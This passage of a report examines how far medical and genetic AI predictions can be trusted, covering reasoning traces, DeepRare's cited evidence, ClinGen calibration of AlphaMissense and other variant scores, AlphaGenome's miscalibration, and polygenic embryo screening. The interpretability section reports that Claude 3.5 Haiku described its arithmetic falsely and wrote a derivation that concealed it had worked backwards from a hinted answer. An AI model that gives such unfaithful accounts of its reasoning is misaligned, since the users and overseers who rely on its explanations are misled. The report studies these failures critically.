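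Keeping the same answer was often reasonable, since two doctors who reviewed 197 of the altered questions judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5 per cent of them. It may also be reasonable for a trace to leave out an age that makes no difference. These explanations fit two other tests less well. Xu and colleagues deleted, shortened or altered steps in the traces and let the models continue from there, and the typical model remained just as accurate. Nine of the models also did no better when asked to reason step by step than when asked for the answer directly.

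Xu and colleagues call these traces decorative, meaning they did not drive the answer. A decorative trace does not necessarily misdescribe what did drive the answer, and it may still help a reader judge that answer. The study covered only multiple-choice questions, and most of the models were small and much weaker than today's best. The researchers had not saved the traces of the three commercial models, so the 72.9 per cent figure does not cover them.

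Harder cases might give a different result. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025), an opinion piece, distinguishes problems that a model can solve only by writing out the steps from easier ones, where it does so out of learned habit. If many exam questions are easy in this sense, a model could answer them without its written steps but still need those steps for a puzzling patient. The piece also warns that future models may do more of their processing in internal states that nobody can read as text.

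### What DeepRare's physician review verified

Geneticists can already use DeepRare, a system that diagnoses rare diseases and gives links to medical evidence for each suggestion, in addition to a trace of its reasoning. The preprint *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) first described the system, and *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

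A host language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, uses more than 40 tools and data sources and combines their results. The doctor enters the patient's symptoms, a file of the patient's genetic variants, or both. Some tools search the medical literature and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases for similar patients. Exomiser, an established program, ranks the variants by how damaging they look and how well the affected genes fit the symptoms. The host model drafts a list of diagnoses, looks up each disease and rules some out. If none is left, it starts again with a wider search. Once it has a final ranking, it writes a rationale with links for each disease.

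The developers compared DeepRare with Exomiser alone on patients whose diagnoses genetic testing had confirmed. Among 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for 69.1 per cent and Exomiser for 55.9 per cent, a difference of about 22 patients. Among 162 patients at a children's hospital in Hunan, the figures were 63.6 and 58.0 per cent, a difference of about nine. Exomiser is itself one of DeepRare's tools, so the differences show how much the language model and the other tools add, which was much less at the second hospital.

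Ten senior physicians then reviewed 180 cases, with three physicians assigned to each. They judged whether each article, case report or website that DeepRare had cited was reliable and directly relevant to the diagnosis. On average, 95.4 per cent of the references in a case passed. The failures included links to pages that did not exist. The abstract reports this result as agreement with the system's "reasoning chains", which suggests a broader task than the one the physicians performed.

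The figure therefore shows that DeepRare usually cites real and relevant sources, which saves a doctor a lot of searching. It does not show that those sources produced the ranking. According to the paper's methods, the host writes the rationale after receiving the finished ranking, so the rationale cannot have caused the ranking. The evidence might have, because the system had gathered most of it by then. The tools do matter overall, since GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 26.1 per cent of cases on its own and in 54.7 per cent as DeepRare's host. To find out whether a particular article affected a patient's ranking, someone would have to remove it and run the ranking again, which the physicians' review did not do.

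A diagnosis can also be wrong when its references are sound. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57.2 per cent of cases on average across the datasets where doctors had supplied only symptoms. If the 180 reviewed cases were at all similar to these, many wrong diagnoses must have come with sound references. Zhao and colleagues' analysis of 200 failures supports this. Specialists attributed only 5 per cent of the failures to false statements or misused evidence. In 41 per cent, the system gave the wrong weight to the patient's symptoms and findings, for example by making too much of a common antibody and too little of a very low enzyme level that pointed to the right disease. In another 38.5 per cent, it confused the disease with one that looks similar.

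A doctor who only clicked the links would miss nearly all of these errors. A specialist who read the rationale as she would read a colleague's argument might notice that it neglects the enzyme level, even if the text doesn't reflect how the system made its ranking. But this depends on her knowledge of the disease, which a non-specialist, who might benefit most from DeepRare, is less likely to have.

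### Looking inside the model

Some researchers try to work out what a network computes by examining its internal activity, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues describe how Lindsey and others did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table for sums of roughly that size. When it was asked how it had found the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. In another example, the model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written derivation ended in 4, but the internal analysis showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

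These methods can therefore expose a false explanation that a reader would have accepted. They can also support a true one, whereas a hint test can do so only for causes that someone planted. But these examples involve short problems with known answers, while a diagnosis may depend on hundreds of facts about a patient. Hatherley and colleagues call this research promising but do not suggest that clinicians can rely on it yet.

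Researchers can learn something about a genomic model without decoding its internal activity. For example, a geneticist can change each DNA letter around a variant, one at a time, and compare AlphaGenome's predictions with and without the change to map which letters the prediction depends on. This tests AlphaGenome itself rather than a simpler model that imitates its outputs, but it can miss effects that depend on several letters at once.

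If the important letters form a site where a known protein attaches to DNA, she has a possible biological reason for the high score, and a laboratory can test in cultured cells whether the variant stops the protein from attaching. Even if it does, that would not show that the variant makes a child ill.

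## How does a score from an opaque model become evidence in a genetic diagnosis?

A geneticist who has mapped which DNA letters a prediction depends on still has to decide how much the prediction should count in a diagnosis. Laboratories make that decision without following the model's reasoning. They treat the score as one piece of evidence among several and weight it by how often similar scores were right about variants that experts had already classified.

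### Five classes and the points behind them

Clinical laboratories sort variants into five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics and the Association for Molecular Pathology published the current rules for this in 2015. The rules list 28 criteria, each for a particular kind of evidence.

Some criteria consider how common a variant is in the population, because one that many healthy people carry is unlikely to cause a rare and severe disease. Family evidence counts towards "pathogenic" if relatives with the disease carry the variant and healthy relatives do not, or if a sick child has a variant that neither parent has. Laboratory evidence comes from experiments on the altered protein. Computational evidence comes from variant effect predictors, which are programs such as AlphaMissense that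 score how damaging a variant is likely to be.

Evidence also has a strength, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. This is how many times more often a finding occurs in disease-causing variants than in harmless ones. *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*, a set of teaching slides by Laner, gives ratios of 2.08 for supporting evidence, 4.33 for moderate, 18.7 for strong and 350 for very strong. Each ratio is roughly the square of the one before, so analysts can add points instead of multiplying ratios. The four strengths are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points, and evidence that a variant is harmless gets negative points.

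The analyst starts from a prior, the probability that a variant is pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence. Analysts usually set it at 10 per cent, assuming that about one in ten variants found in clinical testing causes disease. The variant's total points then determine its class.

| Class | Points | Probability that the variant causes disease |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogenic | 10 or more | Above 99% |
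| Likely pathogenic | 6 to 9 | 90% to 99% |
| Uncertain significance | 0 to 5 | 10% to 90% |
| Likely benign | −1 to −3 | 1% to 10% |
| Benign | −4 or less | Below 1% |

The ranges for the two benign classes come from a draft revision of the standard. An earlier version of the points system required a probability below 0.1 per cent for "benign".

The middle class of variants is so wide that one with a 15 per cent chance of causing disease gets the same label as one with an 85 per cent chance. Laner stresses that even a firm classification is not a diagnosis. A laboratory may correctly call a variant pathogenic although it is unrelated to a child's illness, for example because the disease develops only in people with two faulty copies of the gene and the child has one.

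### What AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome give the laboratory

AlphaMissense gives every possible missense variant a single score, which the laboratory's analyst looks up in a published list. The developers trained the program partly on variants from gnomAD, a database of DNA from the general population, as examples of harmless variants. This is a reasonable approximation, but some healthy people in such a database carry disease-causing variants, and some of them will become ill later.

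AlphaGenome takes a million letters of DNA and predicts how active each gene is, where cells start to copy a gene into RNA, how they cut and join that RNA, how tightly the DNA is packed and which proteins attach to it. It does not produce a score for disease. Avsec and colleagues trained it on human and mouse genomes, and some of its predictions are specific to a single letter. They showed that it could reproduce how certain variants near *TAL1*, a gene that can drive cancer, have their effect.

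A laboratory that compares AlphaGenome's predictions with and without a variant gets thousands of differences. Someone has to choose which difference matters for the disease in question, and in which tissue, before anyone can decide how much weight to give that difference.

### How ClinGen turns a score into a strength of evidence

The 2015 rules counted computational evidence only if several programs agreed, and always as supporting, the weakest level. They did not specify which programs to use or what score was high enough. As a result, many laboratories relied on the developers' cut-offs.

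Some of those cut-offs were poor. The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), a consortium that develops standards for interpreting genes and variants, tested them in 2022 (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*). At the recommended cut-offs, three popular programs, SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD, did not provide even supporting evidence. A CADD score of 20, which laboratories had been reading as a sign of damage, was moderate evidence that a variant was harmless. Requiring the three programs to agree did not solve the problem.

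Pejaver and colleagues replaced these cut-offs with a calibration, which matches a program's scores to how often they prove right. It works on any program that produces a score, however opaque.

They began with variants whose effects were known. ClinVar, a public database, collects classifications from laboratories around the world. The team took rare missense variants that ClinVar listed in December 2019 as pathogenic, likely pathogenic, likely benign or benign, and discarded any with conflicting classifications. They also removed any variants that they knew developers had used to train the programs. This left 11,834 variants in 1,914 genes.

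Nearly half of these were pathogenic or likely pathogenic, far more than among the rare variants people actually carry. The team therefore estimated the true proportion separately. They compared the known pathogenic variants with a large sample from gnomAD and used a statistical method to estimate what share of the gnomAD variants resembled them. They used the result, 4.41 per cent, as the prior.

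Next, they slid a window along each program's range of scores, keeping it just wide enough to contain at least 100 of the known variants and a minimum share of the gnomAD sample. Within the window, they counted the pathogenic and benign variants, weighting the benign ones more heavily to make up for their shortage in ClinVar.

Suppose the window around a score contains 80 pathogenic and 20 benign variants. With ClinVar's proportions and a prior of 4.41 per cent, each benign variant counts about 20 times. The probability that a new variant with this score causes disease is then 80 divided by 480, or about 17 per cent, even though four in five of the known variants in the window are pathogenic. On Pejaver and colleagues' scale, supporting evidence requires a probability of about 10 per cent, moderate evidence 21 per cent and strong evidence 61 per cent, so this score would be supporting evidence.

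The window of nearby scores matters because an average over all high scores can hide unreliable ones. If a program is nearly always right above 0.95 but little better than a guess at 0.6, its average accuracy for all scores above 0.6 may still look good. A patient whose variant scores 0.6 needs to know how accurate the program is near 0.6.

To set cautious thresholds, the team repeated the calculation on 10,000 random resamplings of the known variants to see how much the result could vary by chance. A score qualified for a given strength of evidence only if the pessimistic end of the estimate met the requirement for that strength, both at that score and at every higher one. The team then tested the thresholds on 9,114 variants added to the ClinVar set in the following year. All the programs that had reached strong evidence for pathogenicity met the required standard on the new variants.

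Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, applied the same method to AlphaMissense.

| AlphaMissense score | Strength of evidence | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.990 or more | Strong, pathogenic | +4 |
| 0.972 to 0.989 | Between moderate and strong | +3 |
| 0.906 to 0.971 | Moderate, pathogenic | +2 |
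| 0.792 to 0.905 | Supporting, pathogenic | +1 |
| 0.170 to 0.791 | None | 0 |
| 0.100 to 0.169 | Supporting, benign | −1 |
| 0.071 to 0.099 | Moderate, benign | −2 |
| 0.070 or less | Stronger than moderate, benign | −3 |

The sick child's variant scored 0.93, which earns two points. The laboratory needs at least four more from other sources before it can call the variant likely pathogenic. The developers' cut-offs of 0.564 and 0.34 both fall in the band that provides no evidence either way, as does the 0.278 that AlphaMissense gave the damaging enzyme variant described earlier. The developers' labels wrongly classed that variant as likely benign. A laboratory using the calibrated thresholds would have given the score no weight and looked for other evidence.

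Bergquist and colleagues object that AlphaMissense's developers called 32 per cent of all missense variants "likely pathogenic", because in a clinic the phrase means that several kinds of evidence support the same conclusion. They also found AlphaMissense at best modestly better than the older programs that ClinGen already recommended. A program can rank variants well and still provide little evidence about most of them. *Clinical evidence yield as a framework for evaluating computational predictors*, a preprint that calibrated 12 programs across 367 genes, found this discrepancy in several of the programs.

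A strong score needs support from other evidence because such scores are common. *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* (Stenton, Pejaver and colleagues, 2024) examined the genomes of 300 people with suspected rare diseases. The median was 75.5 rare missense variants per person in genes linked to disease. A typical patient had one variant with a strong score and several with moderate ones. Most of these cannot be the cause of the illness, and many would be in genes where a single faulty copy does no harm. Under the rules, a strong score alone earns four points, which leaves the variant classified as uncertain.

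### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, another patient's variant scores 0.992, which counts as strong evidence, and her family history provides moderate evidence. The arithmetic is the author's own and uses the standard prior of 0.10 and the likelihood ratios above.

A probability of 0.10 equals odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The laboratory multiplies these odds by 18.7 for the score and by 4.33 for the family history, which gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. In the points system, the score adds 4 points and the family history adds 2, for a total of 6. Both results just meet the threshold for "likely pathogenic".

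Now suppose that AlphaMissense is less reliable in this gene than in most, and that a score of 0.992 should count only as moderate evidence. The odds become 0.111 × 4.33 × 4.33, or 2.08, and the probability falls to about 0.68. The correct total is four points, which makes this a variant of uncertain significance. But if the laboratory uses genome-wide thresholds and doesn't know about the problem, it will still report the variant as "likely pathogenic". The patient and her doctor will believe that about one in ten such variants is harmless, when the true figure is about one in three.

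Pejaver and colleagues use a lower prior, 4.41 per cent, and so require higher likelihood ratios of 5.79 for moderate evidence and 33.5 for strong. With these figures, the first calculation again gives about 0.90. In the second, the probability falls to 0.61, so the mistake is slightly worse.

Such an error could affect treatment. A "likely pathogenic" result can lead to preventive surgery or to tests for relatives, whereas doctors are not supposed to base treatment on a variant of uncertain significance. The doctor would see no sign of the error in the report, because the score, the threshold and the sum would all be correct.

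### Differences between genes

This kind of error seems to be common. *Calibration of variant effect predictors on genome-wide data masks heterogeneous performance* (2024) tested two leading programs, REVEL and BayesDel, separately in each of 3,668 genes. Only about a tenth of the score ranges contained enough known variants to test. In about 70 per cent of those ranges, the programs made more mistakes than ClinGen's thresholds allow. About 22 per cent of the uncertain missense variants in these genes had scores in a problem range.

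The 70 per cent figure applies only to the well-studied tenth, and individual results are unreliable because they rest on small numbers of known variants. Nobody knows how the other ranges would perform, but it would be surprising if the thresholds worked much better in less-studied genes.

Genes also differ in the share of their variants that are harmful. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* (Chen, Fayer and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate prior for each of 648 genes. The estimates ranged from nearly zero to 32.2 per cent, with a median of 5 per cent. If the variant in the example were in a gene with the median prior, the same two pieces of evidence would give a probability of about 0.81 instead of 0.90. In the gene with the highest prior, they would give 0.97.

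Chen and colleagues then recalibrated three programs for individual genes. The benefit was large in *MSH2*, a gene linked to inherited cancer risk. Replacing the general thresholds with gene-specific ones raised the share of known variants for which REVEL's scores gave evidence in the right direction from 53 to 93 per cent. For AlphaMissense, the gene-specific thresholds fitted the expected likelihood ratios at least as well as the general ones in 64 of 98 genes, but chance could explain that result.

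Only 132 genes, about 3 per cent of those linked to disease, had enough known variants for this to work with at least one of the programs. For the rest, the researchers pooled known variants from protein domains (distinct sections of a protein) that a program scored similarly. Scores can differ greatly between domains of the same protein. In the protein made from *COL12A1*, for example, variants in the collagen sections tend to score high and those in other sections tend to score low, so one threshold for the whole gene would suit neither group.

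With REVEL, pooling raised the share of known benign variants that received benign evidence by 8.5 percentage points, but lowered the share of known pathogenic variants that received pathogenic evidence by 11.4 points. A laboratory that adopted these thresholds would raise fewer false alarms but leave more real causes of disease uncertain. Whether that is an improvement depends partly on what happens to patients after each kind of mistake, which these statistics don't measure.

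The study is a preprint and its methods are new, but it offers a practical way to deal with failures such as AlphaMissense's errors on *IRF6*. Before relying on a score, a laboratory can check how the program has performed on that gene, and give the score less weight if no record exists. The same reasoning applies to a patient's ancestry, since a program that performs well on average can perform worse for some ancestry groups.

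### When the test repeats the training

Calibration depends on known variants, which can be less independent of the program than they appear. Testing a program on the ClinVar variants used to train it can inflate its measured performance, because the training data included the answers. Pejaver and colleagues removed such variants where they could. This was especially difficult for programs like REVEL, which combine the scores of other programs, because the training data of every component matters too.

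AlphaMissense avoids this problem because its developers did not train it on ClinVar's classifications. A subtler overlap remains, since the experts who classified a variant may have used a predictor. If REVEL's high score helped persuade them that the variant was pathogenic, a later test will count REVEL as correct partly because the experts believed it. A newer program that tends to agree with REVEL would also benefit. Stenton and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration assumes computational tools played no major role in the original classifications, but Chen and colleagues think that experts used predictive evidence for most ClinVar variants.

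Chen and colleagues tested how much this matters by picking out variants that ClinGen's expert panels had classified without any help from a predictor. They could identify these because the panels publish the evidence behind each decision. In 16 genes with enough such variants, the evidence from REVEL with gene-specific thresholds agreed with the panels for 83 to 100 per cent of variants. This is reassuring, but it covers only 16 genes, and specialists have studied them closely.

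They also took 787 variants from the panels' records, replaced the computational evidence with their own and recalculated the points. No variant moved between the pathogenic and benign sides, and the number of uncertain variants fell from 135 to 103. This shows that the new thresholds do not overturn well-supported decisions, but not that the 32 newly classified variants are in the right class.

### Counting the same fact twice

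Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose the moderate evidence in the worked example came from the variant's position in a critical part of the protein, rather than from the patient's family. AlphaMissense probably gave a high score for much the same reason, so the laboratory would be counting one fact twice, once directly and once through the score.

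Nobody can look inside the model and subtract what its score shares with the evidence from the critical position, so Pejaver and colleagues recommend that the two together never count for more than strong evidence. Under this cap, the patient's variant would have four points and stay uncertain. The cap is a rule of thumb and will sometimes be too strict, but a laboratory can apply it without knowing what the program has learned.

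The same problem arises with programs that use a variant's frequency in the population as an input. ClinGen did not calibrate these programs because laboratories already count frequency as separate evidence.

Analysts can also bias the result by trying several predictors and choosing the score they prefer. With more than 400 predictors available, one will probably support whatever the analyst already suspects. ClinGen therefore tells laboratories to choose a single predictor before they see any scores, and preferably before they see the other evidence.

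### Why AlphaGenome has no comparable scale

ClinGen's calibration method needs thousands of variants with known effects. ClinVar supplies enough missense variants, but no comparable set exists for the non-coding variants that AlphaGenome scores, so the method cannot calibrate AlphaGenome's scores for those variants.

In September 2025, a user asked on AlphaGenome's forum what score would justify calling a variant pathogenic. A member of the development team replied that they had no recommended cut-off, and that the right calibration might depend on the type of variant and the type of prediction. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, a July 2026 preprint, quotes this exchange and tests whether a single cut-off could work.

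The study compared AlphaGenome's predictions with the measured effects of 20,549 variants. The measurements came from earlier experiments on 15 stretches of regulatory DNA, in which researchers changed every letter in turn and measured how strongly each altered stretch switched on a test gene in cultured cells.

The predictions were on the wrong scale, by an amount that depended on distance from the start of a gene. They typically varied more than twice as much as the measured effects close to the start, but only a tenth as much at distances of 10,000 DNA letters or more. The same score could therefore be ordinary near one gene and extreme far from another. Ranking all the variants together by score separated those with a real effect from the rest barely better than chance.

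The preprint concludes that AlphaGenome still ranks variants well within a single region, but the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.37 and 0.52 in five of the 15 regions and no higher than 0.26 in the other ten. In the control region of the gene *TERT*, one of the better cases, AlphaGenome ranked a well-known cancer mutation 14th of 777 variants, although it had the largest effect in the experiment.

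The study is small, has one author, and has not yet been through peer review. An altered stretch of DNA may behave differently in a test gene than in its natural place, so some of the mismatch could come from the experiments. Still, the study is a good reason not to borrow the missense approach and apply one threshold across the genome.

A simpler danger is that the model can score the wrong position. Geneticists number positions in the genome according to a reference sequence, and the numbers changed in a newer version. When the author entered the *TERT* mutation with its old number, AlphaGenome returned a score without warning, even though the DNA letter at that position did not match. A laboratory can guard against this by checking the letter first, which requires no understanding of the model.

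Another test is whether AlphaGenome can predict differences between people. Everyone has many variants near any given gene, and a useful model should be able to predict from two people's DNA which of them has the more active gene. Earlier models were often bad at this, and for some genes they tended to predict higher activity in people who actually had lower activity. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* used data from GTEx, a project that measured gene activity in donated human tissue. AlphaGenome predicted the direction of differences significantly better than its predecessor, Enformer, with an odds ratio of 3.0. For some genes, the correlation between predicted and measured activity was negative with Enformer and positive with AlphaGenome.

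That is clear progress, but a doctor cannot tell from an odds ratio against an older model how often AlphaGenome's prediction is right. For now, a laboratory could use AlphaGenome to decide which non-coding variant to test in cells first, but the laboratory has no sound basis for converting the score into points.

### The draft fourth version of the standard

The next version of the classification rules, known as SVC v4.0, will use points throughout and keep the five classes. The developers of ELLA, a variant analysis program, expected it in 2024, according to their *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*. But ClinGen only opened the third phase of its pilot on 14 July 2026, according to its *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). ClinGen still labels the standard a draft and warns laboratories not to use the accompanying calculator for patients.

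An earlier phase tested whether different laboratories would reach the same answer. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues gave experienced laboratories 30 variants and the evidence for each. Each variant received an average of 26 classifications. For 28 of the 30, more than 90 per cent of the classifications agreed on whether the variant was on the pathogenic side, on the benign side or uncertain. Since everyone had the same evidence, this shows that people can follow the rules consistently, but not that the resulting classes are correct.

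A missense variant reached eight points on predictive data alone, enough to classify it as likely pathogenic, and all 25 classifications agreed. Under the current rules, by contrast, a strong score leaves a variant uncertain unless other evidence supports it.

Probably only some of the eight points came from a program. A calibrated AlphaMissense score is worth at most four points, and ELLA's notes on the draft describe a further step in which the analyst compares the variant with known variants nearby. But if the final version keeps this feature, a laboratory could tell a family that a variant is likely pathogenic without any evidence from the patient's relatives or from an experiment on that variant. The accuracy of the calibration for the variant's gene would then matter much more than it does today.

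### What a laboratory can answer for

Nobody can say why AlphaMissense gave the child's variant a score of 0.93, but a laboratory can report which program and version it used, when it chose them, which thresholds it applied and how the program has performed in this gene. It can also show that it did not count the same fact twice. Another laboratory can repeat each of these steps and object to any of them.

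Pejaver and colleagues ask laboratories to report the program's exact version and the raw score, in part so that later researchers can tell which classifications a predictor influenced. If a new study shows that the score thresholds were too lenient for a gene, a laboratory with these records can find the affected variants and reclassify them. Without the records, it would know that some of its reports were wrong but could not identify them. After reclassifying the variants, the laboratory must still decide whether to contact the patients.

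Laner advises analysts never to adopt a classification uncritically, whether it comes from a database, a publication or AI software, and to look for the evidence behind it. For a calibrated score, that evidence is a list of known variants with similar scores. An analyst doesn't need a degree in machine learning to inspect the list, ask how many of the variants are in the same gene and question how experts classified them.

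If a score of 0.93 is moderate evidence that a variant causes disease, some variants with that score are still harmless, and she cannot tell from the program or its calibration whether this is one of them. Her best chance of finding out is to look for another kind of evidence, such as a test of the parents' DNA or an experiment on the altered protein.

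## How can a genetic prediction be tested when its outcome is decades away?

An analyst who doubts a variant's score can test the parents' DNA or order an experiment, and may have an answer within months. Some genetic predictions cannot be checked this way. If a couple choose an embryo because a program predicts a lower risk of heart disease, no laboratory test can confirm the prediction, and the child will probably be middle-aged before anyone finds out.

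Couples face this choice during in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs in the laboratory and transfers an embryo to the uterus. Clinics have long tested embryos for single-gene diseases. Several companies now also give each embryo polygenic scores, which predict a disease or trait from the small effects of many genetic variants. Researchers estimate a weight for each variant by comparing the DNA of large numbers of people. To calculate a score, a program multiplies each weight by the number of copies of that variant the embryo carries, then adds up the results.

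In principle, anyone can follow that addition. But Herasight's account of its own product, *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, describes scores with about 7.3 million variants each, and nobody knows what most of those variants do. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues, 2026) assesses a tool that uses SHAP to split a diabetes score into contributions from individual genes. Since the score is a sum, the split should be exact, but the prediction could still be wrong.

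### Why the record comes too late

Porneso (2026) explains in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that prenatal tests for an extra copy of chromosome 21 work from about ten weeks into a pregnancy. The birth shows within months whether the result was correct, so a laboratory soon knows how often its test is right. A breast cancer prediction can take decades to check. In a study of Chinese sisters described below, the average age at diagnosis was 54. An embryo transferred in 2026 would reach that age in 2080, long after the company had replaced the score or closed.

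Even after decades, one child's outcome would not show whether the prediction was right. A child with a predicted risk of 6 per cent may become ill without the prediction being wrong. The embryos that the parents did not choose never grow up, so the child cannot be compared with them.

Testing such a prediction would require large groups. In *PEStimate*, Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026) modelled a couple in which one partner has schizophrenia, and estimated that screening would lower their child's risk from 7.95 to 6.43 per cent. By this report's calculation, a trial would need to follow about 4,500 such children in each group well into adulthood to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference.

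Parents also cannot reverse their choice of embryo if the score turns out to be wrong, whereas a doctor can stop a useless drug. It is hard to say whom a wrong score harms. The existing child is not worse off than he or she would otherwise have been, because a different choice would have led to a different child. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The parents, however, may have gone through IVF and paid thousands of dollars for a benefit they did not get.

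### The expected gain from choosing the best embryo

Without a record, researchers have to calculate the benefit. For a trait such as height, the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of *n* embryos, in standard deviations of the trait, is:

**E(n) × √(r² / 2)**

Here r² is the share of the variance between people that the score explains. The formula halves it because embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. Klausner and colleagues split each embryo's score into the average of the parents' scores, which all the embryos share, and an embryo-specific part with variance r²/2. Parents can select only on the second part. E(n) is the average amount by which the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution exceeds the mean. It is 0.564 for two embryos, 1.163 for five and 1.539 for ten.

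Suppose a couple have five embryos and the score explains 10 per cent of the variance. Half of 0.10 is 0.05, and the square root of 0.05 is 0.224. The expected gain is 1.163 × 0.224, or about 0.26 standard deviations. On an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that is just under 4 points. Ten embryos would give 0.34 standard deviations, so doubling the number of embryos increases the expected gain by only about a third.

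This is the author's arithmetic, and it assumes that:

- the parents select for one trait only, and would otherwise have picked an embryo at random;
- scores follow a normal distribution, and the parents are no more genetically alike than two random people;
- the 10 per cent figure holds within families;
- any of the five embryos would lead to a birth if transferred.

The last assumption is unrealistic, because many chromosomally normal embryos fail to implant or miscarry. Klausner and colleagues show that earlier estimates were too high because they ignored this. If each of the five embryos has a 50 per cent chance of leading to a birth, and at least one does, the gain in the example falls from 0.26 to about 0.15.

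For diseases, they assume that everyone has an underlying liability and that people whose liability is above a threshold become ill. The table shows three of their examples. The author calculated the last column from their figures.

| Couple | Child's risk without screening | With screening | Couples screened to avoid one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner has schizophrenia; four embryos on average | 7.95% | 6.43% | 66 |
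| One child already has type 1 diabetes, and both parents have high scores; five embryos | 4.45% | 2.24% | 45 |
| Heart disease status unknown; two possible births, avoiding embryos in the top tenth of risk for coronary artery disease | 8.3% | 7.91% | 256 |

Halving the risk of type 1 diabetes is a real benefit for a family with a history of the disease, but it means much less for other couples. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), an ethics opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), gives the example of parents of European ancestry. Screening might lower their child's risk of type 1 diabetes by 35 per cent, but the disease is so rare that the absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points. More than 800 couples would have to screen their embryos to avoid one case.

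### What tests on adults and siblings can show

All these calculations depend on r², which researchers must estimate from people old enough for the disease to have appeared. They can calculate scores for adults whose data they did not use to build the score, then check who developed the disease. This held-out test shows whether the score predicts the disease in new people, but not whether the variants cause it.

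People with similar DNA often live in the same regions and share social circumstances, as Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* points out. A genetic score may therefore reflect the effects of wealth or neighbourhood, which don't help parents choose between embryos that would all grow up in the same family.

Comparing siblings removes most of this problem. Brothers and sisters have the same parents and usually the same home, and chance determines which variants each inherits, just as it does among embryos. If the sibling with the higher score becomes ill more often, the score probably reflects direct genetic effects. Herasight reports that its scores predicted as well within families as in the general population for 16 of 17 diseases, with osteoporosis the exception.

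The advertised benefit can differ considerably depending on whether the test compares siblings or unrelated people. Herasight calculated that its rival Genomic Prediction was advertising a 38 per cent reduction in the risk of type 2 diabetes based on unrelated people, and that the reduction between siblings would be about 27 per cent. Herasight has a commercial interest in this criticism, but Klausner and colleagues, who are academics, also found that Genomic Prediction's calculator overestimates the benefit because it compares unrelated people.

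Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), an academic team in China, tested published breast cancer scores rather than a company's product. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared 74 women who had had breast cancer with 110 sisters who had not. The best of three scores had an AUROC of 0.60, which means that in a random pair of women, one from each group, the woman who had had cancer would have the higher score about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.68, so the score may be only slightly better than chance.

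Wang and colleagues then calculated scores for 1,722 embryos from 310 IVF cycles in which couples were testing for single-gene diseases. Choosing the embryo with the lowest cancer score, rather than the one that looked healthiest under the microscope, gave a score 10 to 12 percentile points lower on average. They stress that this difference in scores does not demonstrate any benefit to health.

Even a perfect sibling study would leave some things untested. The siblings grew up decades ago, with different diets and medicines from a child born today. A variant that lowers the risk of one disease may raise the risk of another that nobody checked. And a study of adult siblings leaves out embryos that did not survive to birth.

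### What companies offer, and how their claims compare

Nucleus Genomics, a US company, offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and to predict traits such as height, eye colour and intelligence (CBS News, 2026, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*). Herasight offers scores for height, longevity and IQ (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*). Genomic Prediction charges $1,000 per embryo and Orchid charges $2,500, on top of $15,000 to $20,000 per IVF cycle (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026, *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil.'*).

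In October 2025, Nucleus Genomics released nine disease models under the name Origin. In its press release, *Genomics Goes Public*, the company promised couples with five embryos a reduction of more than 50 per cent in the risk of common diseases such as Alzheimer's, diabetes and cancers. That is hard to reconcile with the model by Klausner and colleagues. For type 2 diabetes, they use a polygenic score with an explained variance of 21 per cent, which is higher than for most diseases. By this author's calculation, choosing among five embryos would then lower the risk by about 48 per cent if all five could lead to a birth, and by about 29 per cent if each had an even chance of doing so.

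Nucleus announced a newer set of models, Vitruvian, in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company claims a difference of 14 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Compared with choosing at random, choosing the highest-scoring embryo gains only half of that, about 7 points, or about 5 points with five embryos. A 2019 study in *Cell* had estimated a gain of 2.5 points with five embryos.

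Nucleus's calculation is correct. If the score explains about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, as the company says, the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is 7.1 IQ points with ten embryos and 5.4 with five. The dispute should therefore be about the 19 per cent. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, which is the right kind of test, but then adjusted the result upwards because the short reasoning test the siblings had taken is unreliable. If each embryo has an even chance of resulting in a birth, the expected gain from five embryos drops to about 3 points.

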